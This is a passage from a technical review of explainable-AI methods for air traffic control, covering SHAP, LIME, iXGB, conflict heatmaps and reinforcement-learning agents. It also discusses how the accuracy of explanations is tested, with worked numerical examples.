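The late aircraft's contribution is the average of 12 and 18, which is 15 minutes. The restriction's contribution is the average of 12 and 6, which is 9 minutes. Together they add up to the 24 minutes above the baseline.

For any number of features n, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, give the average as:

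φⱼ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {j}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out feature j, and |C| is the number of features in C. v(C) is the model's output with only those features present, so the bracket on the right is the change in that output when j is added. The bracket on the left is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in C come before j. With two features, this share is always one half, as in the example.

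Ebensperger and colleagues list three properties that make these values attractive. The contributions add up exactly to the prediction, and a missing feature gets a contribution of zero. If a model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before in every combination of other features, that feature's contribution cannot fall.

The contributions explain why the model predicts 34 minutes rather than the average 10, but they do not forecast how much each remedy would save, so they may not help with the next decision. If the flow manager gets the restriction lifted, the prediction drops by 12 minutes, to 22. The restriction's contribution is only 9 minutes because it includes just half of the 6 minutes that the two problems cause jointly.

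### Calculating the contributions with dozens of inputs

With 42 features there are 2⁴² combinations, or about 4.4 trillion, to run through the model. SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, is a family of methods that makes the calculation practical. Some versions exploit the structure of a particular kind of model, such as decision trees. Ebensperger and colleagues use Kernel SHAP, which needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It works as follows:

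1. Choose a sample of combinations, each marking some features as present and the rest as absent.
2. Build a complete input for each combination. Present features keep their real values, and absent ones get values from past cases, because most models cannot run on a blank.
3. Run the model on these inputs.
4. Give each combination a weight.
5. Fit the additive formula to the weighted outputs and read off the contributions.

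A combination with k of M features present has a weight of (M − 1) divided by the product of k, M − k and the number of ways to choose k features from M. With four features, this gives 0.25 to combinations with one or three features present and 0.125 to those with two. Combinations with almost no features or almost all features present get the most weight because they come closest to isolating a single feature's effect.

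In the invented take-off case, Kernel SHAP gives the same contributions as averaging over orderings. The fitted formula has to match the predictions of 10 and 34 exactly. No pair of fixed contributions can also match both 22 and 16, so the best fit overshoots each by 3 minutes, giving 25 and 19. Subtracting the baseline of 10 leaves contributions of 15 and 9.

The treatment of absent features is a weak point. Filling them in from past cases can create situations that never occur, such as thick fog combined with a flag for clear weather, and the model's output for these may mean little. Qian and colleagues avoid this by averaging the output over situations that do occur alongside the features still present. But if late aircraft and flow restrictions usually come together, the presence of one is evidence of the other, so this method can assign a contribution to a feature the model ignores.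 The two methods can therefore give different contributions for the same flight, even when both are calculated correctly.

Operators also need fewer numbers than the method produces. The runway software has separate inputs for the eastward and northward parts of the wind, and one for each hour of the day. Ebensperger and colleagues compute each input's contribution and then merge related inputs into groups, but for groups such as wind they average the contributions instead of adding them. If the two wind inputs contributed 8 and 4, the group would get 6 rather than 12, so the displayed numbers would no longer add up to the output.

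Developers can combine the input contributions for many single outputs into a global explanation. Ebensperger and colleagues found that wind, cloud ceiling and visibility mattered most at the three large US airports in their data, with the hour of the day also important at Denver. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), which concerns industrial compressed air, adds a level between single-output and global explanations by plotting each input's contribution against its value. For the runway software, such a plot could show whether better visibility stops mattering beyond a certain distance. An engineer could compare this result with what controllers know about the airport, but the plot would not help a controller decide whether to change runways now.

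### LIME: fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, relies on the assumption that even a complicated model behaves simply close to any one case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. For a flight with a predicted delay of 34 minutes, the procedure that Islam and colleagues describe would go like this:

1. Simplify: convert the flight's inputs to a standardised scale.
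2. Perturb: create many imaginary flights by altering those inputs.
3. Query: run the original model on each imaginary flight to get a predicted delay.
4. Weight: favour the imaginary flights that most resemble the real one. Islam and colleagues describe this step as drawing samples according to their similarity.
5. Fit: train a simple model, usually a linear one, on the favoured flights.

The coefficients of the simple model serve as the explanation. A display might show them as bars, red for inputs that lengthen the delay and green for inputs that shorten it.

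Standardising an input means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. This is harmless for some purposes, but it can distort explanations in regression, where the output is a quantity such as minutes rather than a category such as "late". Suppose inbound aircraft arrive 10 minutes late on average, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. An aircraft that is 40 minutes late becomes 1.5, and one that is 5 minutes late becomes −0.25. The first aircraft is eight times as late as the second, but standardising removes that ratio and gives the two values opposite signs.

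If the fitted model adds 6 minutes of take-off delay per standardised unit, the aircraft that is 5 minutes late gets a contribution of −1.5 minutes. This is correct as a comparison with an average flight, but a flow manager who reads it as the effect of arriving 5 minutes late would wrongly conclude that the lateness reduced the delay. Islam and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on regression, expect LIME to do worse than SHAP on take-off delay because the original proportions are lost.

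Like SHAP, LIME explains why the model produced this output. Its coefficients are also slopes, so they give rough answers to some "what if" questions. In the example, a coefficient of 6 minutes per 20 minutes of lateness means that another 10 minutes of inbound delay would add about 3 minutes at take-off. Such estimates are reliable only for small changes from the real flight and may fail for a large one, such as lifting a flow restriction. LIME's simple model may not even reproduce the original model's prediction for the flight it explains.

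### Rules and counterfactuals from iXGB

*iXGB*, by Islam, Ahmed and Begum, reports that air traffic controllers who saw how much each feature contributed to a predicted delay found this understandable but of little operational relevance. They wanted features whose values they could act on. In response, Islam and colleagues built a method, also called iXGB, that presents a prediction as a rule and lists changes that would alter the prediction.

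iXGB explains models made with XGBoost, a popular prediction method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each new tree corrects some of the error that the earlier trees leave. A prediction from 500 trees follows 500 paths at once. To extract a rule, iXGB finds the cases most similar to the one in question, follows all of them through the last tree only, and merges the conditions along their paths.

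Islam and colleagues compare the rules that iXGB and LIME produce for one car in a standard fuel-economy dataset. The iXGB rule requires a weight between 2,305 and 2,337.5 pounds, sets conditions on six other features, and predicts 19 miles per gallon. LIME's rule allows any weight from 2,157 to 2,672 pounds and predicts 23.66. In the flight data, the average iXGB rule applied to about 3% of cases and the average LIME rule to about 20%. Islam and colleagues consider the narrower rules better because a local explanation should describe one case and not generalise.

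Their choice of the last tree is open to question, however. They reason that it leaves the smallest error, but it only adds a small final correction to a prediction that comes mostly from the earlier trees. An input could change within the limits of the rule and still send the flight down a different path in an earlier tree, changing the prediction. The rule therefore gives some of the conditions behind a predicted delay, but meeting them does not guarantee the same prediction.

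A counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that would produce a different output. In the invented take-off case, one counterfactual is that the predicted delay would be 16 minutes if the inbound aircraft were on time. A flow manager can use this to decide whether a replacement aircraft is worth arranging.

iXGB looks for counterfactuals among real cases. It sorts the flights into clusters with similar characteristics, picks the flights nearest to the one in question from the other clusters, and lists how their inputs and predictions differ. Because these flights took place, their combinations of inputs are possible, whereas LIME's imaginary flights may not be. But the clusters depend on the inputs and not on the predicted delay, so iXGB can overlook a closer match in the same cluster that has a different prediction.

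The counterfactuals that Islam and colleagues give for take-off delay are much harder to use than the invented one. All five change all five inputs at once. One raises every input by 2 and lowers the predicted delay by 5%. Another lowers one input by 118 and the flight's duration by 56, raises the other three slightly, and lowers the predicted delay by 10%. A flow manager could not tell which changes matter, and cannot shorten a flight's duration at will.

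Even a clear counterfactual describes only how the model behaves. For example, a flight's predicted delay might fall by 18 minutes if the inbound aircraft were on time. Whether the flight would actually leave 18 minutes earlier depends on whether the model has captured the causes of delay or only patterns that usually accompany it.

### Building a heatmap from the plans a search has tried

An advised turn, unlike a predicted delay, raises the question of why the software chose it over the other turns available. The genetic algorithm in the simulator study by Cartocci and colleagues tries many alternatives before it proposes a solution. The conflict-resolution heatmap, which comes from the same European research project as iXGB, shows these alternatives on the controller's screen.

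Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, explain that the algorithm varies its candidate flight paths by adding turning points. The software then builds the heatmap from the candidates, both good and bad:

1. It separates the paths that keep aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart from those that bring them closer.
2. It blurs each path with a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped curve that is highest on the path itself and fades to either side.
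3. It adds up the blurred paths, so that places where many candidates pass get a high density.
4. It draws the outlines of the dense areas, in green for the good paths and red for the bad ones, and filters out less relevant candidates.

Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, show how to read the result with an example in which flight AFR3218 can keep to its path or turn left, while KLM1258 and EZY208 have to turn left. The point where green changes to red shows how long the controller can wait before turning the aircraft. Cartocci and colleagues describe another case, in which the software advises flight IBE752 to turn right. A controller wonders whether it could turn left instead, and the heatmap shows that it should not.

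The heatmap therefore works well for answering "why not that?" and some "what if" questions, such as what happens if a controller extends a turn. It is less informative about why the software preferred one green path to another, because that depends on the candidates' scores, which the map does not display. The colours also use a stricter limit than the rules, so a path that leaves 6 miles between aircraft appears red even though it is legal.

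A controller could misread the map in two further ways. Each candidate is a joint plan for several aircraft, but the map colours the airspace for each aircraft separately. Where green and red overlap, an aircraft can pass only if another one turns far enough, and two green paths from different candidates may conflict. The density also reflects where the algorithm searched, so an area may have no colour because the algorithm barely tried it, not because it is unsafe.

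Hurter and colleagues also designed a storyboard that shows the advised solution step by step. It can include a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution", which is what the controller would have to do if they did not carry out the advised solution at once. The limit solution answers the common question of what happens if the controller waits, and it keeps the instructions for different aircraft together. However, the storyboard gives controllers more to read, and some experienced controllers found even the simpler heatmap cluttered.

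### Explaining agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions in a simulation and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Over many attempts it develops a policy, which assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study on an agent from the British research programme Project Bluebird, describes a neural network with about 8,320 parameters. That is tiny by current standards, but far too many for a person to read as reasons. The rewards encourage the agent to keep aircraft apart and close to their routes, and to avoid unnecessary instructions. The agent has so far worked only in simulation.

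Explaining such an agent is harder than explaining a predicted delay, because the agent chooses an action for its expected consequences over many later steps. It might turn an aircraft now to make room for a descent four minutes later. A list of the inputs that influenced the turn would not reveal that reason.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) applies a simple explanation technique to an agent that steers one aircraft around a no-fly zone in a square of airspace 40 miles across. At each step the agent can turn 5 degrees left or right, or keep its heading. Its network estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward expected after taking it, and the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. To explain a choice, Mehmeti and colleagues calculate how steeply that Q-value changes with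 each input and plot the results as a bar chart called a saliency map. The zone's coordinates had the tallest bars when the aircraft was near the zone, and the distance to the target had the tallest bar towards the end. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift in priority from safety to reaching the target.

An input can have a tall bar in the chart without affecting which action the agent chooses. Suppose the Q-values for left, straight and right are 50, 60 and 40, and moving closer to the target raises them to 70, 80 and 60. The distance to the target would then have a tall bar, although the agent would go straight in either case. To explain a choice between actions, the method would have to use the differences between their Q-values. In the setup that Mehmeti and colleagues describe, the no-fly zone is always in the middle of the square. The agent never encountered a zone anywhere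 else, so tall bars for the zone's coordinates are poor evidence that it learned to respond to them.

Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, a thesis at TU Wien, tackles the choice between actions more directly. Hamm combines three kinds of explanation in BlueSky-Gym, a simulation environment for training air traffic agents:

- SHAP-based saliency maps show which aircraft influenced the agent's decision most. A controller could learn from one that a turn is mainly a response to one particular aircraft, but not why a turn the other way would have been worse.
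- Action heatmaps show which action the policy would choose across a range of situations, and where it would switch from one to another. They suit questions such as what the agent would do if the other aircraft were 3 miles further away, but give no reason for the switch.
- Mixture-of-experts agents divide the work between following the route and evading other aircraft, and readable rules decide which of these takes priority. A display can then show the current priority, although the rules do not explain the exact size of a turn.

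The mixture-of-experts agent is partly readable by design, while the saliency maps and action heatmaps are post hoc explanations. When Hamm tested the explanations on 26 people from industry and research, participants' understanding improved by 19% to 61%, depending on the task. Their trust rose by only 0.22 points on a five-point scale.

Another approach, called distillation, is to replace the whole policy with a readable imitation. Qian and colleagues do this for agents that play video games such as Ms. Pac-Man. They record each situation a trained agent encounters over 1,000 games and the action it chooses, then fit a decision tree to the records. They use SHAP separately to show which features mattered. The trees generally imitated the agents better than linear models did.

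A tree like this could show a controller what an agent generally does and when, which is hard to learn from explanations of single decisions. But the tree describes the original agent only where the two behave alike, and the records may include few examples of rare emergencies. The trees for the games also split on 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and these numbers have no obvious meaning. An air traffic agent whose inputs are distances and bearings would avoid this problem.

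The Project Bluebird case study suggests two further signals that indicate when a recommendation needs a closer look, but not why the agent made it. Many agents have a second network that estimates the expected future reward from the current situation. A sudden drop in this estimate could warn a controller that the situation is getting worse, although a low estimate does not mean that the agent will fail. Developers can also measure how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities across actions. If it gives left and right turns 50% each, the agent has no clear preference, whereas 95% for a left turn shows a clear preference that could still be wrong.

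Some reasons for an agent's behaviour lie outside the traffic situation. It may recommend an unnecessarily sharp turn because its designers gave too much weight to staying on route and too little to a comfortable margin between aircraft. Saliency maps and action heatmaps would show the agent responding consistently to the traffic, and the fault would be hard to detect from any one decision. The case study therefore proposes that developers analyse how each part of the reward shapes the policy and record why they chose those weights. This is work for engineers and regulators before the agent reaches a control room.

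## Computational tests of whether explanations are accurate

SHAP and LIME return a list of contributions for any prediction, whether or not the list describes what the model did. For example, a display might attribute most of a predicted take-off delay to the aircraft's late arrival from its previous trip. A flow manager will believe this, because late arrivals often cause late departures. But the model may have relied mainly on the hour of the day, since late arrivals are more common in the evening. The explanation would then be clear and plausible but wrong about the model. The manager may not find out until an aircraft arrives late one morning and the model fails to predict the delay.

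Expert approval does not show that an explanation is accurate either. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) discusses software that classifies medical scans. An explanation can correctly highlight the tumour even if the software did not rely on it.

A direct check would compare the explanation with each input's true contribution to the model's output. For a model with 500 decision trees, nobody knows those contributions, and if they were known, a post hoc explanation would be unnecessary. Expert opinion about what causes delays is not a substitute, because fidelity is how well the explanation matches the model rather than the world, and an accurate explanation of a bad model ought to look strange to an expert.

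Most papers that apply explanation methods do not test the explanations. *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) reviews 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that call their models explainable. Mainali and Weber counted almost any check as an evaluation, even a case study, but found none in 152 of the papers (81%), a figure that Islam and colleagues cite in their study of take-off delay. The review includes only open-access papers that cite SHAP or LIME, so the figure may not hold for other methods. People who invent methods seem to test them more often. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) covers more than 300 papers that introduced a method, and a third of them offered only anecdotal evidence.

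### Removing inputs and watching the prediction

The most common tests change the inputs that an explanation names and record what happens to the output. One of them, comprehensiveness, measures how far the prediction falls when the tester removes the named inputs, and a large fall counts in the explanation's favour. Another, sufficiency, measures how far it falls when the tester keeps only those inputs, and a small fall is better.

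The two tests can disagree. In an invented model, the predicted delay for every flight starts at 10 minutes. A late aircraft adds 20 minutes and so does a late crew, but the two together add only 20, because the flight waits for both at once. A flow restriction adds 8. For a flight with all three problems, the model predicts a delay of 38 minutes. The main reason is the late aircraft according to one explanation and the flow restriction according to another.

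| Input named | Prediction without it | Prediction with only that problem |
|---|---|---|
| Late aircraft | 38 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Flow restriction | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |

The restriction ranks above the late aircraft on comprehensiveness, because removing the late aircraft does not change the delay while the crew is also late. The order reverses on sufficiency, because the late aircraft alone accounts for most of the delay.

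Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between these two tests, and between each of them and a third, infidelity. Infidelity compares the change in output predicted from the contributions with the actual change. Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight tests in all and trace the disagreements to the assumptions behind each test about what an explanation means.

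| Possible claim | How a test checks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The contributions predict or track changes in the output | Change some inputs and compare predicted with actual changes | Infidelity |
| The output depends on the named inputs | Disturb those inputs and see whether the output moves | Comprehensiveness |
| The named inputs are enough to support the output | Keep those inputs, disturb or remove the rest, and see whether the output holds | Sufficiency |

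A list of contributions does not show which of these claims is intended, so Shanklin and colleagues argue that the test should depend on how the explanation will be used. A flow manager deciding whether to get a restriction lifted needs to know what the prediction depends on, so comprehensiveness is the better test. Sufficiency may suit an analyst who wants one cause that accounts for most of the delay.

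A much weaker check is whether the contributions add up to the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods that guarantee the correct sum pass this check automatically. If two problems together add 24 minutes, contributions of 23 and 1 minutes pass, and so do contributions of 15 and 9.

### What to put in place of a removed input

A tester who removes an input has to replace it with something, and the choice of replacement can determine which explanation scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that this happens even for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

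Suppose a model predicts delay by adding half a minute for each minute the aircraft is late and 2 minutes for each knot of crosswind. The aircraft is 40 minutes late and the crosswind is 5 knots. Replacing each input with zero lowers the prediction by 20 minutes for lateness and 10 for wind, so an explanation that ranks lateness first scores higher. If the tester instead adds the same small random amount to each input, the wind changes the prediction four times as much, and an explanation that ranks wind first scores higher. Both rankings are correct, because the first test measures how much each input adds to this prediction and the second measures how sensitive the model is to a small change in each input.

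Picard and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. When the test removed the most important pixels first, the ranking of the methods changed depending on whether those pixels were replaced with a grey value, random noise or shuffled pixels. The reverse procedure, which starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first, gave steadier rankings. However, 80% of its score came from images unlike anything the model had seen in training, and the model's output on such images is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. None of the standard replacements removed the information in a region while keeping the image realistic.

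Flight records raise similar difficulties. Setting an aircraft's lateness to zero describes an ordinary punctual flight, but a tester who sets the cloud ceiling to zero to remove the weather from the calculation is instead describing thick fog.

### Stability when the model is retrained

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the case or the model changes little. Stability is easy to measure because it requires no correct answer for comparison, but it does not guarantee fidelity. For example, a program that attributed every delay to the weather would be perfectly stable, even when the model had relied on other factors.

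Sometimes the two conflict. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete in the sense of ranking every input. The core of the proof is short:

1. Take two inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as two measures of how late an aircraft is.
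2. Training can produce one good model that relies more on the first measure and another that relies more on the second.
3. A faithful ranking must put the first measure on top for one model and the second on top for the other.
4. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so it cannot be faithful to both unless it declares a tie, and then it is not complete.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of them. For some pairs of inputs, retraining with a different random seed reversed their order half the time. These rankings measure importance across a whole dataset, but a flow manager could still notice the instability if the main factor on a display changed after routine retraining while the predicted delays stayed almost the same.

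Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties. The averaged ranking is much steadier than a single model's, but a control room uses only one model, and the average may not describe it. The average is better suited to an engineer who wants to know which inputs generally matter in the data.

Correlated inputs may also make individual rankings less accurate. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies fidelity tests to many models that predict almost equally well. On California house prices, the correlation between SHAP's rankings and the models' behaviour averaged about 0.62, where 1 is perfect and random rankings score about 0. On a harder task with 11 correlated chemical measurements, the scores were about 0.3.

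### When two methods give different explanations

A developer who has no correct explanation to check against might run two explanation methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often found that methods disagreed. The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. They mostly did not compare the numbers, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's contributions measure different things.

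Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into scores for how closely two explanations agree. Feature agreement is the share of top inputs that the two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that are in the same position in both. Suppose SHAP lists, in order, the late aircraft, the restriction and the wind, while LIME lists the restriction, the hour and the late aircraft. Feature agreement is 0.67 because they share two of three inputs. Rank agreement is 0 because neither shared input is in the same position in both lists.

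When two explanation methods disagree, the developer has reason to look further but cannot tell from the disagreement which explanation is better. Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Agreement does not prove that the explanations are accurate, since two methods can share a mistake. SHAP and LIME, for instance, both query the model on artificial cases that may never occur.

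### Models whose true contributions are known

Researchers can test explanation methods on a model simple enough that the correct explanation is known. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) built 2,000 formulas that add up separate terms, each using one or more inputs. The value of each term is its true contribution to the output. They gave SHAP, LIME and three other methods access to the formulas' outputs and measured how far the explanations were from the true contributions.

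SHAP was the most accurate, but every method got worse as the formulas gained more inputs and more terms that combined them. LIME failed to explain many of the harder formulas, which made its average look better than it should. Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models on real data. For Boston house prices, SHAP's error was 0.001 on a scale where 0 means the correct proportions, while LIME's was 0.182 for a neural network and 0.709 for a simpler model. On small images of handwritten digits, SHAP's error rose to 0.049. They also found that a method's contributions can add up to nearly the right prediction but still divide it wrongly among the inputs.

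This is the strongest evidence for SHAP, but the test is easier to pass when inputs interact. In the take-off example used to explain Shapley values, 6 of the 24 extra minutes arise only when the late aircraft and the restriction occur together. SHAP and LIME have no separate entry for this joint effect, so Carmichael and Scheirer would compare the sum of the two contributions with the true total of 24. Any two contributions that add up to 24 would pass, whether SHAP's 15 and 9 or the reverse. The test therefore cannot show whether a method divides a joint effect sensibly, and joint effects are common in the complex models that most need explaining.

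A newer benchmark, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), constructs correct explanations for simple images, time series and tables by intervening on the inputs. Its scores compare how a method and the correct explanation spread importance over the inputs. This comparison suits heatmaps, but it would miss an important error when the explanation is of a delay in minutes, because doubling every contribution leaves the spread unchanged.

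### Proven limits on feature attribution

Even correctly calculated contributions may not show how a model would behave if something changed. Model A in the table is the one from the take-off example, and model B is also invented.

| Problems present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Late aircraft only | 22 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Flow restriction only | 16 minutes | 30 minutes |
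| Both | 34 minutes | 34 minutes |

For a flight with both problems, SHAP attributes 15 minutes to the late aircraft and 9 to the restriction in both models. But lifting the restriction cuts model A's prediction by 12 minutes and raises model B's by 2. A reader could not tell from the SHAP contributions which change to expect.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for methods that are complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the output, and linear, meaning that the explanation of two models added together is the sum of their separate explanations. SHAP is both. For reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, such methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring the model's behaviour, though the theorem does not show that they always fail. Bilodeau and colleagues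 recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, a flow manager's software could recalculate the delay without the restriction.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) raises a different objection to SHAP, using a model with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is always 1. If the first input is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. When both inputs are 1, the first input alone determines the output, yet SHAP gives it a contribution of 0 and gives the second input 0.25.

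The score of 0 is arithmetically correct. The average output is 0.75. Learning the first input's value before the second raises the expected output by 0.25, and learning it afterwards lowers the expected output by 0.25, so the two effects cancel. An operator who read the 0 as "this input did not matter" would be wrong, though a defender of SHAP could reply that the method only promises an average of this kind. A deletion test would expose the problem, because changing the first input to 0 moves the output to 1.5, while changing the second does nothing. Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores based on which inputs are enough to guarantee the output.

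### A benchmark built from European flights

Islam and colleagues designed their evaluation for aviation, where the original data are often confidential. They started from the 7.6 million flight records, which cover May to October 2019, and generated 180,000 synthetic cases:

1. They grouped the real flights into clusters with similar patterns. Three standard methods for choosing the number of clusters gave three answers, so they settled on six, which separated the average delays most clearly.
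2. They picked 300 flights at random from each cluster.
3. They made 100 altered copies of each flight by adding random changes, averaging zero, to continuous inputs such as times. Categories such as the airport stayed the same.
4. They gave each copy a delay drawn at random from its cluster's range.

The continuous inputs in the synthetic data had distributions close to the originals. Islam and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on 144,000 of the cases and kept 36,000 for testing. They then needed a reference explanation to compare SHAP and LIME with, and built one from case-based reasoning, which predicts an outcome from similar past cases. Their version, additive case-based reasoning or AddCBR, finds the three most similar flights and averages their delays. When it judges similarity, it weights each input by its importance in the XGBoost model. It then divides the predicted delay ŷᵢ among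 the inputs:

γᵢ = ŷᵢ / Σⱼ xᵢⱼωⱼ  and  φᵢⱼ = γᵢxᵢⱼωⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of input j for flight i, ωⱼ is that input's weight, and γᵢ scales the contributions φᵢⱼ so that they add up to the prediction. Suppose an aircraft is 40 minutes late and a restriction imposes a 20-minute delay, and these inputs have weights of 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying each input by its weight gives 20 and 5, which add up to 25. If the predicted delay is 30 minutes, γᵢ is 30 divided by 25, or 1.2, and the contributions are 24 and 6 minutes.

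AddCBR's predictions never differed from XGBoost's by more than 1.22 minutes. Islam and colleagues took this, and the consistency of AddCBR's rankings across clusters, as support for using it as the baseline.

The ranking score compares each method's order of inputs with AddCBR's and gives most weight to the top of the list. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The impact test measured how far XGBoost's prediction moved when an input's value was multiplied by each whole number from two to six.

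| Result | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ranking score | 0.852 | 0.844 |
| Standard deviation of the ranking score | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Average change in prediction, top five inputs | 27.0% | 20.8% |
| Average change in prediction, bottom five inputs | 16.0% | 18.2% |
| Is the gap between top and bottom significant? | Yes (p = 0.001) | No (p = 0.217) |

Their remaining measure, the coefficient of quartile variation, describes how widely a set of values spreads:

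CQV = (Q₃ − Q₁) / (Q₃ + Q₁)

A quarter of the values lie below Q₁ and a quarter lie above Q₃. If Q₁ and Q₃ for aircraft lateness in one cluster are 10 and 30 minutes, the coefficient is (30 − 10) / (30 + 10), or 0.5. Islam and colleagues reason that similar flights should get similar explanations, so an input's contributions should vary about as much as its values. SHAP came closer to this than LIME, though both were well short of AddCBR. Islam and colleagues conclude that SHAP explains this kind of prediction better than LIME, whose weakness they attribute to its standardising of the inputs.

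### How much the flight benchmark can establish

The ranking score measures agreement with another explanation. AddCBR takes its weights from the model under study, but these weights summarise the model's behaviour over all flights and may not describe its behaviour on any particular one. Nearly identical predictions do not settle whether they do, since two models can predict the same delay for different reasons. The synthetic data cannot settle it either, because the delays are random within each cluster and the data therefore contain no true contribution for each input, whereas Carmichael and Scheirer could read such contributions from their formulas.

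The formula can also produce absurdly large contributions when some inputs are negative. A timing difference, for example, may be negative when an aircraft is early. If the two products are 20 and −18, their sum is 2. A predicted delay of 30 minutes then makes γ equal to 15, and the contributions become 300 and −270 minutes.

The gap in ranking scores is 0.008, about a fifth of the standard deviation. With so many test cases, the average difference may be real, but the scores for individual flights overlap so heavily that it gives little reason to prefer SHAP's ranking for any one flight. The difference is clearer among the five most important inputs overall, where SHAP matched all of AddCBR's and LIME matched only three.

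The impact test is less decisive than it looks. LIME's top five inputs had significantly more effect than its bottom five within each of the six clusters, and in the sixth its gap of 10.1 percentage points was wider than SHAP's 7.4. LIME failed only when Islam and colleagues combined the clusters, and they acknowledge that it is designed to explain single cases. They also compared each method's top inputs only with its own bottom inputs, and did not test SHAP's gap against LIME's. Multiplying values by up to six creates flights that could hardly exist, such as one whose aircraft is four hours late instead of 40 minutes, and leaves inputs of zero unchanged.

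Quartile variation also works poorly with negative numbers. SHAP measures contributions from the average prediction, so many of them are negative. If a quarter of an input's contributions lie below −4 minutes and a quarter lie above 5, the coefficient is 9 divided by 1, or 9. With −5 and 5 it is undefined, although the contributions have hardly changed. The measure can also penalise an accurate explanation when a model has a threshold. If a model ignores lateness below 30 minutes, aircraft between 5 and 25 minutes late should all get the same contribution for lateness, even though their lateness varies. AddCBR does well on this measure partly because its contributions are designed to be proportional to the inputs, apart from the scaling.

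All the results come from one dataset and one type of model. Islam and colleagues repeated the work with two and eight clusters, but used the same flights. Their preference for SHAP is still credible, because Carmichael and Scheirer reached the same conclusion independently, in tests where the true contributions were known. Standardising, the suggested cause of LIME's worse performance, cannot be the whole explanation, because Carmichael and Scheirer converted LIME's coefficients back to the original units before scoring them and LIME still did much worse than SHAP.

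### Accurate explanations and the people who read them

These tests can detect an explanation that misdescribes the model, which is why Islam and colleagues call such testing a prerequisite for trials with users. Because no operator takes part, the tests cannot show whether operators understand an accurate explanation or make better decisions with it. For example, a controller may understand every number on the screen and still accept a bad advisory because the numbers look thorough.

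Few developers of explainable AI test their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 0.7% of papers did so, based on a search that gathered over 18,000. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* reports a much higher share, one in five, among papers that introduced a method at major conferences.

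## Controlled experiments on transparent automation across industries

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run controlled experiments on transparent automation for more than a decade. They usually script the software's advice and reasoning themselves, so they can choose which recommendations will be wrong and know the right response on every trial.

In the standard design, participants get the same kind of advice throughout, but the screen shows more of the reasoning behind it on some trials than on others. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) used this design for a task with several uncrewed vehicles. The software recommended a first and a second plan for every mission, and its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions. Each participant worked at three levels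 of transparency. Performance and trust rose with the level of transparency, while workload and response time did not.

### Telling better judgement from greater agreement

The number of recommendations operators accept is a poor measure on its own. For example, if 80 of 100 recommendations are correct, explanations that expose errors might cut acceptance from 90 to 78 while raising the number of correct decisions from 82 to 86.

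Experimenters therefore report the hit rate, which is the share of correct advice that operators accept, separately from the correct rejection rate, the share of wrong advice that they reject. Many also calculate two quantities from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

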